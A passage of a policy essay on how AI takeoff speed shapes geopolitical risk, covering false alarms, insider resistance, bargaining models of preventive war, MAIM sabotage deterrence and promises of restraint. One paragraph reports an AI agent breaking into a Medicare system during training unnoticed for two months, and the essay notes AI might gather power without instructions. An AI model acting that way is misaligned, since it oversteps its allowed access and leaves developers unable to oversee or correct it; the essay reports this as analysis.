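Poor visibility can also make a rival see a decisive lead where none exists. In AI Frontiers' example, China is stockpiling advanced chips for a national cloud computing service, but American analysts notice the stockpiling and conclude that China is racing ahead. The United States begins sabotage, and China retaliates.

*The Manhattan Trap* more optimistically describes a superintelligence project as highly distinguishable from civilian AI, and gives this as one reason a treaty would be verifiable. That may be true for inspectors who can enter the buildings and ask questions, but it's much less likely for analysts who have only satellite pictures and purchase records.

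People can easily read ambition into infrastructure spending. *America's Superintelligence Project* (2025), which discusses what a national American programme should look like, cites Chinese infrastructure investments of about a quarter of a trillion dollars, adjusted for local prices. It treats them as a possible first decisive move towards a national project and as a reason for the United States to hurry. But the same spending would also make sense for a country that only wanted more computing power for its businesses. So a false alarm can start a race even if nobody considers an attack.

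Because decisive leads are rare, most alarms could be false even if the intelligence is fairly good. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that in any year there is a 2 percent chance that a rival is close to a decisive lead. Analysts raise the alarm 90 percent of the time when a rival is close and 10 percent of the time when none is. An alarm then has only about a 16 percent chance of being genuine. If a second, independent source with the same error rates agrees, the chance rises to 62 percent, and a third such source raises it to 94 percent. Two reports based on the same chip purchases wouldn't count as independent.

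If each check takes a month, a government that expects takeoff to last four years can wait for all three. One that expects a three-week takeoff has to act on the first alarm or risk being too late, and about five times out of six that alarm would be false. Since the government doesn't know how long a takeoff will last, its fear of a fast one could cause a conflict even if takeoff turned out to be slow or hadn't begun.

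The leader can make the same calculation. AI Frontiers describes a spiral in which each side expects to be attacked if it looks close to superintelligence, and so considers attacking first. Whether a state would accept a war on such weak evidence depends on how much it fears being overtaken. A fast takeoff is likely to go unnoticed only if rivals weren't already worrying about it in the years before.

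### Resistance from inside

People inside the project could notice the first sign on the day it appeared, without waiting for satellite pictures or stolen documents, and they might be able to stop the work within hours. Even a three-week takeoff would leave them time to resist.

*Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project* (2025) proposes ways to make this easier in a single national project. Staff would have protected channels for dissent, and whistleblowers would get stronger legal protection. Both technical staff and leaders could trigger an emergency pause. The project would have to make a positive case for safety at a formal checkpoint before each new stage, and a board of technical experts would have legal authority to block the training of new models. If a takeoff involved a new model every few days, a board that took two weeks over each decision would slow it considerably. A leader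 who wanted to consolidate power quietly would have little reason to adopt these rules voluntarily.

The project's own government could also intervene early. *Whether governments will control AGI is important and neglected* argues that existing laws seem adequate for a government to take control of advanced AI as a national security technology, if officials take its potential seriously. Informal monitoring is relatively easy, and officials could increase it as the technology gets closer. In the timing condition, D and A may be much smaller for the home government than for any foreign rival.

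But the government might prefer to use the project instead of stopping it. The people best placed to resist at home would then be working for it. The same essay warns that government control could put power in dangerous hands and make the international race more hostile.

Legislators, judges and generals outside the project would still have reasons to object. *The Manhattan Trap* points out that whoever controls a superintelligence strong enough to defeat foreign armies would also have a decisive advantage over the rest of their own country, which would make a successful coup far more likely. But a secret project would keep most of these officials uninformed until late.

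A developer's own staff may also notice less than one would expect. OpenAI found the Medicare breach nearly two months after its own agent had broken in, and only through a retrospective review of billions of training and evaluation runs. An AI system that began to gather power without instructions could therefore surprise its developer as well as rivals. According to The News International, OpenAI has since added real-time monitoring that raises an alarm when a model in training uses the internet without authorisation.

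Bostrom distinguishes between the people who work on a project and those who control it. A laboratory may employ thousands while a handful make the decisions, and the employees are the most likely to leak information or refuse to cooperate. As AI takes over their work, fewer people remain who could warn outsiders.

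## Why might a rival fight rather than be overtaken?

A government that notices a foreign project pulling ahead could attack it, give in, or bargain for a share of whatever the project produces. Since war destroys things that both sides want, political scientists have long asked why states fight when they could negotiate.

The usual starting point is political scientist James Fearon's 1995 article *Rationalist Explanations for War*, which treats war as a lottery in which both sides suffer losses. Suppose two states disagree over something worth 1, each has an even chance of winning a war, and fighting would inflict losses worth 0.2 on each. Each can then expect 0.5 − 0.2 = 0.3 from fighting, so both are better off with any division that gives each of them more than 0.3. Because war always brings losses, divisions that both sides prefer to war exist even when one side is much stronger.

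Fearon gives two main reasons why states may still fail to agree. One is that they may misjudge each other, since each has a motive to exaggerate its strength and hide its weaknesses. AI could make such mistakes more common. Matthew Rendall, Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum point out in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* that AI systems are harder to count than planes or missiles. A secret cyberattack could also leave one side unaware that its forces were compromised, so two states might go to war with each expecting to win.

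Fearon's other reason is the commitment problem. A rising power can't credibly promise not to exploit its future strength, so a bargain that both sides prefer to war may fail. In 2006 the political scientist Robert Powell showed that a large, rapid shift in power can cause war this way even if nobody misjudges anything. Patell and Guest (2026) cite his article in *Demonstrating Restraint* as the standard example of bargaining that collapses despite complete information on both sides.

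### When does a declining state attack?

A simple model similar to Powell's shows when a declining state would rather fight. Two states divide a benefit worth 1 every year. The declining state would win a war with probability p1 this year and p2 next year, when the shift in power is complete. The winner takes the whole benefit for good. If there is a war, the declining state loses c every year from then on. The discount factor δ is today's value of a benefit worth 1 next year, so with δ = 0.9, a benefit of 1 every year forever is worth 1/(1 − δ) = 10.

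Fighting now is worth (p1 − c)/(1 − δ) to the declining state. To prevent the war, the rising state can offer at most this year's entire benefit, which is worth 1. From next year it will offer only enough to make fighting unattractive. That amount is (p2 − c)/(1 − δ), or nothing if the weaker state would lose more than it gained by fighting. So the declining state attacks if

(p1 − c)/(1 − δ) > 1 + δ·max(0, p2 − c)/(1 − δ).

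The rising state would be willing to promise more than the right-hand side to avoid a war, but next year it would have no reason to keep the promise. The table shows three cases with p1 = 0.5 and δ = 0.9.

| Chance of winning next year | Yearly cost of war | Value of fighting now | Best credible peace | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 0.3 | 2.0 | 1.0 | Attacks |
| 45% | 0.3 | 2.0 | 2.35 | Settles |
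| 5% | 0.45 | 0.5 | 1.0 | Settles |

At a yearly cost of 0.3, the declining state attacks if its chance of winning would fall to 41 percent next year, a drop of nine points. Yet the same state could lose 45 points over ten years without attacking if it lost 4.5 points a year, because the rising state's concessions each year would outweigh that year's decline. In this model, a slow takeoff is more peaceful than a fast one, contrary to the common hypothesis.

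In the last row, the declining state settles because war is worth only half a year's benefit and the rising state can offer a full year's. This assumes the shift takes a year. If it takes a month, the rising state can credibly offer only a month's benefit, and the declining state attacks even at the higher cost of war.

If c is larger than p1, fighting is worth less than nothing, and no shift in power can justify it. A full nuclear war would probably make c larger than p1 for anyone. The argument for a preventive attack between nuclear powers therefore depends on whether the attacker believes it can keep the war limited.

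The model also makes attacking look more attractive than it is, because it assumes that a victory lasts forever. Bombing a few data centres might delay the leader by only a year, after which the declining state would face the same choice again. The model also treats each state as a single rational decision-maker. *AI takeoff and nuclear war*, an essay that draws on Fearon's work, adds national pride as a contributing factor, though not a sufficient cause of war. Leaders may refuse to trade away sovereignty even when the world needs them to coordinate, either from conviction or because they fear looking unpatriotic.

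### Attacking before the takeoff

A fast takeoff could produce the kind of shift that makes war attractive in this model, while leaving hardly any time to start one. A rival that needs six months to respond can't stop a three-week takeoff, so it would have lost the chance to fight by the time its motive was strongest.

A government that expected a three-week takeoff sometime in the next few years would have its best chance to attack before the takeoff began, while the leader's AI was still too weak to change the outcome of a war. Rivals that anticipate a takeoff may therefore attack before it starts. *The Manhattan Trap* also concludes that rivals would have to attack before the leader had superintelligence, because if they could still deter the leader afterwards, its advantage wouldn't be decisive.

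A leader needs surprise as well as speed to consolidate quietly. *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence*, from the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), argues that a takeoff lasting months to years would probably give China time to notice and respond. A large algorithmic breakthrough could catch China off guard, but IAPS thinks such a breakthrough would be surprising given how steady progress has been.

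Governments may not act on forecasts alone, however. Rendall and his co-authors expect policymakers to dismiss superintelligence as science fiction as long as they have no concrete evidence or experience of it. They think a preventive war would be especially likely if the other side's AI systems were evidently going through an intelligence explosion. If takeoff lasts years, that evidence could arrive with plenty of time left to act, but in a three-week takeoff it would come too late, and only a government willing to start a war over a forecast could act in time.

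### Attacking on suspicion

In Powell's account, the rising state gets stronger whatever anyone does. In Alexandre Debs and Nuno Monteiro's 2014 article *Known Unknowns*, the rising state chooses whether to arm. If a rival could always see this choice, and would lose less from a preventive attack than from the coming shift in power, it would attack if the state armed. The state would therefore not arm, and there would be no war.

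War becomes possible when the rival can't be sure whether a state is arming. The state may then arm in the hope of finishing unnoticed, and the rival may attack on suspicion, sometimes hitting a state that wasn't arming at all. Debs and Monteiro explain the American invasion of Iraq in 2003 this way. If they are right, a takeoff that everyone can see could be safer than one that rivals can only partly see. A state knows that a visible project will provoke an attack, so it can hold back, but it is tempted to gamble on a partly hidden one.

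AI development is harder to deter than a weapons programme. A state that gives up a nuclear bomb loses little else, but one that stopped its most advanced AI research would also give up economic growth and medical progress. A state might therefore carry on under threat and tell its rivals, perhaps truthfully, that the work was civilian.

The model above can be used to work out how likely a rival must think it is to be overtaken before it attacks. Suppose the declining state has an even chance of winning a war today, and next year that chance will either stay the same or fall to 5 percent. If the yearly cost of war is 0.3, fighting now is worth 2.0 to the state, while peace is worth 2.8 if its chance stays the same and 1.0 if it falls. The state therefore attacks if it thinks the fall is more than 44 percent likely. If the yearly cost is 0.1, the threshold drops to 17 percent.

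In the earlier example of false alarms, one alarm made a real threat about 16 percent likely, and a second independent alarm raised this to 62 percent. If attacking would bring the state the larger loss, it attacks after the second alarm and has a 38 percent chance of being wrong. If attacking would bring the smaller loss, a single alarm brings the state to the brink of attacking, even though the threat is probably not real. States are therefore most likely to use a form of attack by mistake when they would lose little by using it.

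### The trap in racing

Supporters of an American race to superintelligence usually assume that the first state to build it would gain a decisive military advantage. They also assume that states are well informed, fairly rational and mainly concerned with their own survival. *The Manhattan Trap*, by Corin Katzke and Gideon Futerman, accepts both assumptions for the sake of argument and examines what would follow.

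If both are true, China and Russia would see an American project as a threat to their existence and have good reason to attack data centres or chip factories before the project was complete. Some American statements would add to their worries. Katzke and Futerman quote Dario Amodei, head of the AI company Anthropic, who hoped democracies could use AI to achieve "robust military superiority" and an "eternal 1991".

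They allow three exceptions. Rivals might not realise how important superintelligence is, but this contradicts the assumption that states are well informed. The leader might keep its project secret, which they consider almost impossible. Or rivals might expect to win themselves, which requires a race so close that the leader can't be sure of winning.

The last exception reverses the usual view of a close race. A rival that is two months behind can try to overtake instead of going to war. If the gap grows to two years, that option disappears, and an attack may look like the only way to avoid defeat. A wide lead that rivals can see could therefore lead them to attack, as in the case of visible decline.

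Katzke and Futerman recognise that nuclear retaliation would threaten the attacker's survival too, but they argue that an attacker might use hackers, conventional weapons or even small nuclear weapons and expect the war to stay limited. Having non-nuclear options could make war more likely, since the attacker might think these were less likely to provoke full retaliation. Katzke and Futerman also mention that Russian planners have discussed limited nuclear strikes, and that China's nuclear build-up has cast some doubt on its promise not to use nuclear weapons first.

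Suppose a declining state that strikes data centres loses 0.1 a year if the strike stays limited and 10 a year if it leads to nuclear war. With the large shift in the table's first row, the state attacks if its expected loss is below 0.4, so it would have to believe that the chance of escalation was below about 3 percent.

The argument rests on its opponents' assumptions, so it shows only that anyone who expects superintelligence to be decisive should also expect rivals to consider war. It doesn't show that an attack is likely. Katzke and Futerman conclude that states should prefer that they all hold back, and that each will race only if it believes the others will.

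### How likely is a preventive war?

Burdette and Demelash (2025), in *The Risks of Preventive Attack in the Race for Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, analysed three scenarios to judge whether the conditions for such a war would be met, and concluded that the probability of war is low in absolute terms. They study artificial general intelligence (AGI), which they define as AI that matches or exceeds human performance across a broad range of tasks, a lower bar than superintelligence.

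Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, summarises their framework in his newsletter, *Import AI 430* (2025), as having four variables, each with a counterpart in the inequality.

| Variable in the framework | Counterpart in the model |
|---|---|
| What kind of shift in power the state expects | The fall from p1 to p2 and the time it takes |
| How well preventive strategies would work | p1 |
| What those strategies would cost | c |
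| Whether conflict with the rival seems inevitable | How little the state expects from peace after the shift |

The model assumes an answer to the last of these questions, which is that the rising state always takes as much as it can from the weaker one. But if Britain expected Canada to overtake it, it would presumably not expect to lose everything, and so would have no reason to attack. Two states with the same forecast of AI progress could act very differently because they trust their rivals to different degrees.

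Leaders are most likely to attack if they believe that AGI will bring explosive growth and a decisive military advantage, especially if they also expect rapid change and a lasting benefit for whoever builds it first. If AI spreads slowly through armies and economies, leaders may feel they have time to catch up. Clark concludes that government advisers may give leaders more reason to strike by explaining more effectively how powerful AI could become.

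Burdette and Demelash also found that states are more likely to attack to preserve a monopoly on AGI than to prevent one. The version from the research organisation RAND, *Evaluating the Risks of Preventive Attack in the Race for Advanced AI*, repeats this finding for preventive attacks in general, including those short of war.

One reason for the difference may be that a monopolist is more likely to win now, so in the model it would accept a much higher yearly cost of war. Suppose a monopolist has a 90 percent chance of winning a war today and expects this to fall to 50 percent once its rival has AGI too. It would fight at any yearly cost below 0.8. The follower in the table's first row, whose chance falls from 50 to 5 percent, would fight only at costs below 0.4. The monopolist would accept the higher cost even though it has less to lose from waiting, since it would still have an even chance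 later.

LawAI, a think tank on law and AI, imagines a country with AGI using the equivalent of 100 million Alan Turings to break through its enemies' cyber defences. Such a country might attack before anyone else had the same ability, though a rival's nuclear weapons might deter it.

The leader may also attack, a danger that the common hypothesis misses because it focuses on followers who resist. A leader with a narrow lead has little time before its monopoly ends, so it has more reason to hurry. A leader with a wide lead can wait, but its followers may grow desperate. The size of the lead may therefore affect who attacks as much as whether anyone does.

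### Where the three accounts differ

Rendall and his co-authors give reasons for and against expecting a rival to fight. Among the reasons against, they note that people tend to dismiss superintelligence as science fiction, and they doubt that an attack would work. Cyberattacks might not be enough to stop the leader's programme, and physical strikes would hit a nuclear-armed country. It's also hard to imagine the United States or China going to war over something as seemingly harmless as training a computer program.

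The United States risked nuclear war in the Cuban missile crisis, and a government might take that risk again rather than accept a rival's decisive advantage. A war over AI might also begin in Taiwan, which makes a large share of the world's advanced chips. The dispute over Taiwan's status could already lead to a Sino-American war, and fear of losing the AI race could turn a crisis there into a war even if nobody had planned a preventive one.

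AI could also make such a crisis harder to control. If armed forces automate more of their decisions, leaders have less time to think. Even an unjustified fear of a disarming strike might make them quicker to use their weapons. But Rendall and his co-authors also mention that AI could help monitor arms agreements and make binding commitments easier, and that rapid economic growth might ease tensions.

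Katzke and Futerman, Burdette and Demelash, and Rendall's group largely agree that leaders might go to war if they were convinced that a rival was about to become unbeatable and that a limited attack could stop it. Such leaders "might roll the iron dice", as Clark quotes from the RAND version. The three groups disagree about how often leaders would hold both beliefs. Katzke and Futerman take the first as given and consider the second plausible. Burdette and Demelash think war is unlikely overall, and Rendall's group think the first belief is rare today but could spread quickly once there was visible evidence for it.

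The low estimate seems the most reasonable for now, because leaders have neither firm evidence of a takeoff nor an obviously safe way to attack. It may not hold during a visible takeoff, when a rival would have that evidence and might be held back only by the danger of nuclear war and doubts about whether an attack would work.

Governments could also discourage attacks by making them less effective. The RAND version suggests that states should spread out their data centres, reinforce them and build spares, so that a rival couldn't stop AGI by hitting a few sites. Frelinger and Mueller (2026), in *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability*, similarly want the United States, whoever wins the race, to protect its AI industry and prepare to counter rivals' new weapons. In the model, these measures lower p1. But they would protect a cautious leader and an aggressive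 one equally well, so they could also help a project that intended to take over.

### Can a leader promise restraint?

A believable promise would address the motive for war more directly. Patell and Guest ask how the United States could convince rivals that it would refrain from "trampling", their term for using powerful AI to threaten rivals' survival. They don't ask it to give up AI or even a decisive advantage. They think restraint would serve American interests, because a war with China would be extremely damaging to the United States even if it won. During the Cold War, the United States sometimes designed its nuclear forces for stability rather than victory.

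Decisive power makes promises less believable in two ways. The first is the power-shift problem. A country that makes a promise now may have to keep it when it is far stronger, and penalties that matter now may not matter then. A trillion-dollar fine would hurt the United States today, but might mean little after AI had multiplied the size of its economy. The second, which Patell and Guest call the type-shift problem, is that the country's aims may change. Elections bring in new leaders, and even the same leaders may want different things once domination is within reach, so a rival could fully believe the current president and still fear the next one.

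States often try to show good intentions by making a sacrifice that a hostile state would avoid. This fails if the sacrifice is the same whatever the state does later. Suppose a peaceful government and an aggressive one would each lose 10 in a preventive war, but the aggressive one would gain another 50 by conquering its rivals later if it avoided that war. The peaceful government would sacrifice up to 10 to avoid the war, and the aggressive one up to 60. An aggressive government can therefore copy any sacrifice that a peaceful one would make, even if it is made in instalments.

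A government could send a better signal by publicly promising to respect other countries' sovereignty, because it would then lose its reputation if it broke its word. But American voters might not punish a president for breaking a promise to an adversary, particularly if they gained from it, and other countries would have few ways to punish a state that no longer needed them. Patell and Guest think the state would still have some reason to keep its promise, because ruling as a global tyrant may be less attractive than outgrowing everyone else, but they doubt that this would be enough.

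The United States could instead hand over a deposit that it would lose if it attacked. For example, it could keep many of its AI chips in a country it didn't control and use them remotely. If it attacked a rival, the host country could seize or destroy them. The deposit would have to be enormous to outweigh the gains from world domination, and Congress might never agree to it. The United States could also use its new power to take the chips back, though it would then have to overcome the host and the rival at once. More speculatively, it could deposit things that AI can't make more plentiful, such as prized historical artefacts.

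Patell and Guest use "foreclosure guarantees" to mean measures that would make trampling very difficult or impossible. For example, developers might build AI systems that couldn't design decisive weapons, or that would refuse to design them even if their own government asked. If a rival were certain that such a guarantee worked, the commitment problem would disappear.

Nobody yet knows how to make AI refuse reliably, and a rival would find the guarantee very hard to check. It would have to inspect the systems it knew about and make sure there were no others. Even a harmless research system could invent something with military uses, or help build a successor without the guarantee. Developers could design a system to pass its limits on to every later generation, but this might prevent them from correcting a dangerous mistake.

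Weapons could also be limited to defence, such as an "active shield" that fires only in response to an attack, so its owner couldn't use it to start a war. It might still worry a nuclear rival, because a defence that stops retaliation makes it safer to strike first with other weapons.

Some ordinary measures also have problems. Congress could demand a greater say before the United States attacks another country. One past bill defined a significant armed conflict as a combat operation that involves members of the armed forces and that lasts more than a week or is one the president expects to last that long. A first strike with AI-designed weapons might be over sooner and involve no soldiers, so the law would need a different definition. Stricter oversight of secret weapons programmes could backfire, because rivals might take it as a sign that AI-designed weapons were on the way.

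The fact that private companies build the most powerful American AI might not reassure a rival. When Google DeepMind's AlphaGo beat the best human Go players, Chinese military researchers treated the company's abilities as an extension of American state power. They might see American AI companies the same way during a takeoff.

Patell and Guest are more hopeful about rivals that aren't sure they are in danger. Suppose China thinks there is a 50 percent chance that AI can give anyone a decisive advantage, a 50 percent chance that the United States would be the one to get it, and a 50 percent chance that the United States would then trample China. The overall chance of being trampled is 12.5 percent, below both thresholds in the earlier example of suspicion. If American restraint reduced the last figure to 20 percent, the overall chance would fall to 5 percent. The United States could therefore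 lower the risk of war without proving that it would never attack.

*Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*, an essay from a RAND initiative on the geopolitics of AGI, also favours restraint and assurance over threats of preventive war. But assurance takes time to build. One proposed way to limit AI through its hardware might take several years to develop, and diplomats can reassure a rival about changing intentions only if they keep talking to it. In a three-week takeoff, the leader would have to rely on guarantees already in place.

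The size of the lead also affects how long the leader's promise has to last. A rival that expects to catch up in seven months needs the promise to hold only until then, but one that never expects to catch up needs it to bind future governments too.

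## Could rivals stop the leading project by threat or sabotage?

A government that distrusts the leader's promises but doesn't want a full war could damage the leader's AI project, or threaten to. *Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) proposes the best-known plan of this kind, Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM).

### How MAIM would work

Hendrycks and colleagues expect a government that sees a rival getting close to superintelligence to disable the rival's project. The system could destroy everyone if the rival loses control of it, or let the rival dominate everyone else if it keeps control. Both outcomes threaten the government's survival, so it has reason to act without waiting to see which one it gets. The researchers hope that a state expecting this response won't bid for dominance.

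The United States and China would each make and face this threat. IAPS suggests that Russia may have more reason than China to use sabotage, because Russia has no other way to compete in AI. In a September 2025 AI Frontiers essay answering MAIM's critics, Hendrycks and Adam Khoja say they think such a state might even prefer war if it lost hope of disrupting its rivals' projects or stealing their best models. They add that the leading country's allies would also be alarmed, since an AI that escaped control would threaten them too.

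Rivals would act mainly in response to an intelligence recursion, in which AI does AI research without people. They would escalate in steps, starting with espionage and covert sabotage, then moving to open cyberattacks, physical strikes on data centres, and finally hostilities that threaten more than AI. The leader would have a chance to back down after each step.

MAIM is partly a prediction and partly advice on keeping the threat stable. Hendrycks and Khoja argue that states can already disrupt one another's frontier AI, which depends on enormous data centres and a fragile chip supply chain, so the threat exists whether or not anyone makes it official policy. The advice is that states should tell one another which kinds of AI work they would find intolerable and how they would respond, and should avoid fortifying their data centres in ways that rivals could take for a drastic escalation.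 IAPS mentions building data centres far from important civilian and military sites, so that an attack would kill fewer people. Hendrycks and Khoja want MAIM to hold for some years, until states can move to an arrangement that inspectors can verify.

### The comparison with nuclear deterrence

The name recalls mutual assured destruction, the Cold War situation in which each side could devastate the other even after suffering a nuclear attack. Under MAIM, however, states threaten to act in advance rather than to retaliate. Hendrycks and Khoja compare MAIM to American efforts to stop Iran's nuclear programme.

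Wildeford and Delaney, in *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won't work*, list the features that made nuclear deterrence reliable. A missile launch is unmistakable, the victim can see it coming and knows who fired, and enough weapons survive to hit back with near certainty. The weapons also don't launch themselves, and both sides understand these facts. They find that MAIM clearly lacks some of these features and may lack the others. Hendrycks and Khoja reply that several of the features matter only for retaliation, since sabotage can ruin a project even if nobody learns who did it. This is a good answer on attribution, but a threat of sabotage still needs a recognisable trigger and a good chance of success.

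David Abecassis of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) describes a threat to spoil a project as deterrence by denial, which works by convincing a state that its effort will fail. Deterrence by punishment works by threatening to make the state worse off even if the effort succeeds. He argues that denial tends to be more stable but may be too weak to deter a state unless failure looks almost certain.

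Suppose superintelligence is worth G to a state, the project to build it costs K, and a rival's sabotage would stop the project with probability q. On average, the state gains (1 − q)G − K by trying, so if it decides on that basis, the threat of sabotage deters it only when q is greater than 1 − K/G. If superintelligence is worth ten times the project's cost, sabotage has to work more than 90 percent of the time. If the rival also imposes a punishment that does harm equal to four times the project's cost, whether or not the sabotage works, the figure falls to 50 percent. Abecassis therefore thinks Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM) would probably have to rely on punishment, which is more dangerous. He allows that cautious leaders might give up even when the average gain is positive, because they don't want to lose a huge investment.

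In *Seeking stability in the competition for AI advantage*, Rehman, Mueller and Mazarr (2025) raise the related objection that a state that stops its AI programme loses about as much as one whose programme a rival destroys, so it may as well carry on and hope the programme survives. Hendrycks and Khoja answer that the threat is useful even then, because the state has to spend money on protection that it could have spent on research, and if it ignores every warning, its rivals learn how determined it is. But MAIM would then slow down and expose a bid for dominance rather than prevent it.

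### Where would a rival draw the line?

The leading project could approach superintelligence in small steps, none of which seems worth a war. If capability doubles every four months, a rival that tolerates each monthly rise of about 19 percent will have tolerated an eightfold rise after a year.

Hendrycks and Khoja propose recursion as the line. Abecassis doubts that this would work, because AI already helps with AI research and its contribution will grow smoothly. Even developers can't predict exactly what their next model will be able to do, and they can keep improving it after training. He also thinks the line may come too late, because rivals would have no time to respond if recursion produced superintelligence within days or weeks. Hendrycks and Khoja say that, according to most projections, this would take months to years.

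They also argue that a limit doesn't have to be precise to work. American generals have suggested that a sufficiently destructive cyberattack on critical infrastructure could bring a nuclear response, and nobody has tested that threshold by taking down the American power grid. Laws often use vague words such as "reasonable" and still influence what people do. If talks fail to make a limit clear, a mild act of sabotage can show the leading project that it has crossed it.

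Vague limits are most useful when governments have time to clarify them. If takeoff lasted several years, governments could discuss each new development, but the leader would also have more opportunities to advance in small steps. If it lasted three weeks, the change would be obvious, but any discussion would come too late. Recursion therefore works best as a trigger if takeoff lasts roughly between several months and a few years.

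In her chapter of the volume by Kreps and colleagues, the political scientist Sarah Kreps argues that the greatest danger is a long period in which states are unsure what their rivals can do, and that a faster, more transparent race could be safer. Under MAIM, a long period of uncertainty would give each side more occasions to sabotage a project it had misjudged. But speed helps only if the race is transparent, because a fast, secret project would leave rivals just as uncertain and give them less time to ask questions.

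The size of a project's lead affects how threatening it looks to rivals when it crosses a red line. A commenter who defends MAIM under Wildeford and Delaney's article points out that states should fear a gap in capability rather than a high level of capability. If two projects begin recursion in the same week, neither may gain much over the other. If one begins a year earlier, the same step looks like a bid for dominance. A red line defined only by what the leader is doing doesn't account for this difference.

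Abecassis suggests drawing the line much earlier, at the manufacture of advanced chips or their concentration in data centres. Rivals could monitor these more easily, and the speed of takeoff would matter less because the aim would be to prevent takeoff altogether. This would delay some of the benefits of advanced AI, and the line would somehow have to allow for the large data centres that already exist.

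Earlier lines might also avoid a circular problem in MAIM. Hendrycks and colleagues want states to use the threat of sabotage to obtain inspections, to make up for how little outsiders can see. Abecassis objects that a state would need those inspections to know when to carry out the threat. A state could instead threaten something unrelated to AI until the leader let inspectors in, but he expects states to resist this as blackmail.

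### Could the leader protect its data centres?

Wildeford and Delaney expect a determined state to put data centres underground, spread training across many sites, or move the work elsewhere after an attack. Better algorithms might also let a project use fewer chips, leaving rivals less to attack.

Hendrycks and Khoja reply that the largest data centres are too big and give off too much heat to go underground easily. Protecting them would take time and money and make the leader less competitive. A leader who fortified everything while refusing to negotiate would also confirm its rivals' suspicions. The defender of MAIM quoted above adds that states might agree to keep their computing power centralised so that it stayed vulnerable.

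The larger a project's lead, the more easily it can accept the delay that comes with protecting itself. Suppose that fortifying its data centres delays its research by five months. A project that is seven months ahead would keep a lead of only two months, while one that is two years ahead would still lead by nineteen months.

Takeoff speed determines when the leading project has to build its defenses. It can fortify new sites during a takeoff that lasts several years, but in a three-week takeoff it has to rely on defenses it built beforehand. Rivals could see that earlier construction and might attack before it was finished, even if nobody was close to superintelligence yet.

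### How much would a delay help?

Most sabotage would delay a project rather than end it. Developers can return to an earlier copy of a model if someone spoils its training, and they can rebuild a data centre. Abecassis notes that even Stuxnet, the computer worm that damaged Iran's nuclear programme, probably affected only about 11 percent of the centrifuges it could have reached.

The table shows how a six-month delay would change leads of different sizes, assuming that only the leader loses time and that capability doubles every four months. The last column gives the share of its computing power the leader would have to lose for its lead to disappear. It uses the estimate, from the comparison of the United States and China, that each doubling of computing power is worth about three and a quarter months.

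| Lead before sabotage | Lead after a six-month delay | Leader's capability relative to the rival's, before and after | Computing power a rival must destroy to erase the lead |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 months | Rival is 4 months ahead | 1.4 times, then half | 35% |
| 7 months | 1 month | 3.4 times, then 1.2 times | 78% |
| 13 months | 7 months | 9.5 times, then 3.4 times | 94% |
| 24 months | 18 months | 64 times, then 23 times | 99.4% |

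These figures are rough, especially for the longest lead, and the last column assumes that the leader doesn't replace its lost chips. By the same estimate, losing 11 percent of its computing power would set the leader back a little over two weeks. The leader could also protect its research by diverting chips from serving customers. If it raised research's share of its chips from a quarter to three-quarters, it could lose two-thirds of all its chips and continue its research at the same pace.

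Delaying the leading project until its lead is nearly gone is enough to keep a rival in the race in a slow takeoff, but may achieve nothing in a fast one. Suppose sabotage cuts a seven-month lead to one month. If takeoff then lasts four years, the two projects go through most of it at the same time, but if it lasts three weeks, the leader finishes before its rival begins. In a fast takeoff, a rival therefore has to erase the whole lead or delay the leader long enough to reach an agreement.

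A fast takeoff also makes milder sabotage less effective. Spoiling a model sets the leader back by roughly the time it spent training that model. If each generation takes six months, the loss could be serious, but if each takes a week, the leader recovers in about a week. Rebuilding a data centre takes as long as it would in a slower takeoff, unless AI has also sped up construction. A rival facing a fast takeoff would therefore have to rely on more violent measures, such as destroying data centres.

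When competitors are close, sabotage can reverse their positions and give the former leader the same reason to attack that its rival had. In the table's first row, the rival turns a two-month deficit into a four-month lead. If both sides lose six months, the gap between them doesn't change. Abecassis says that in the strategy exercises he has seen, the two sides usually sabotaged each other covertly and both continued more slowly.

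A delay may be most useful for the negotiations it allows. IAPS expects that if China were worried enough to attack American AI, it would also accept limits on its own AI, which would make it easier for the United States to agree to a joint slowdown. If China kept racing while it sabotaged American projects, the United States would be more likely to escalate. Sabotage could also make a government reluctant to use its models in weapons, because it would be unsure whether someone had tampered with them.

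### Would a rival dare to attack a nuclear power?

Wildeford and Delaney think the possibility of escalation is MAIM's biggest weakness. America's 2018 Nuclear Posture Review said the United States might respond to a sufficiently damaging cyberattack with nuclear weapons. A missile strike on an American data centre would be even more provocative. China's leaders might rather risk American domination than nuclear war, and if American leaders expected this, they could ignore China's threat.

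In *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*, Michael Mazarr of RAND says neither country could hit hundreds of AI-related targets in the other's territory without using nuclear weapons. He adds that a state that reached superintelligence before it was attacked could then prevent the attack.

Hendrycks and Khoja answer that intelligence agencies and military hackers already prepare to disrupt rivals' technology, so they wouldn't need a new mission. They accept that bombing a data centre seems outrageous today, but point out that mutual assured destruction would have sounded absurd in 1930, and argue that norms can change once governments understand what is at stake.

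But one of their own examples weakens their argument. They say America's vague threat of nuclear retaliation for an attack on its power grid shows that unclear limits can deter, since no country has attacked the grid. If that threat protects the grid, it probably also protects large data centres from the more destructive kinds of sabotage. It would be much less likely to deter espionage or a small cyberattack, but these would cause only short delays.

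A threat to attack the leading project is easiest to carry out when the lead is small, which is also when rivals need it least. If the leader is two months ahead, a limited attack might restore the balance, but a rival that close can still try to overtake. Closing a two-year gap would take an enormous attack, with a much higher risk of nuclear war. A rival that far behind could still hope to frighten the leader into negotiating, since the leader might not want to find out how far the rival would go.

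### What if the ladder leads to war?

Rehman and colleagues expect MAIM to make each side watch the other with near-paranoid intensity, and warn of a "hair-trigger balance of AI terror". They also call the threat of sabotage unilateral and coercive. Hendrycks and Khoja respond that the bid for dominance is the coercive act and sabotage is self-defence. They argue that poor intelligence and sudden breakthroughs would make any race to superintelligence dangerous, but that MAIM reduces this danger because states would exchange warnings and start with mild measures.

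Some risks of the race would exist without MAIM. But a government that has publicly promised to sabotage certain projects may feel obliged to do it, even on weak evidence, so that its next threat is credible. MAIM makes war less likely only if such threats prevent more attacks than they cause.

Warnings also take time. Suppose a rival uses five levels of pressure and waits a month after each for the leader to respond. The sequence takes five months, which fits easily into a four-year takeoff. A three-week takeoff would be over before the first month's wait ended, so the rival would have to start with a severe attack or begin the sequence before takeoff.

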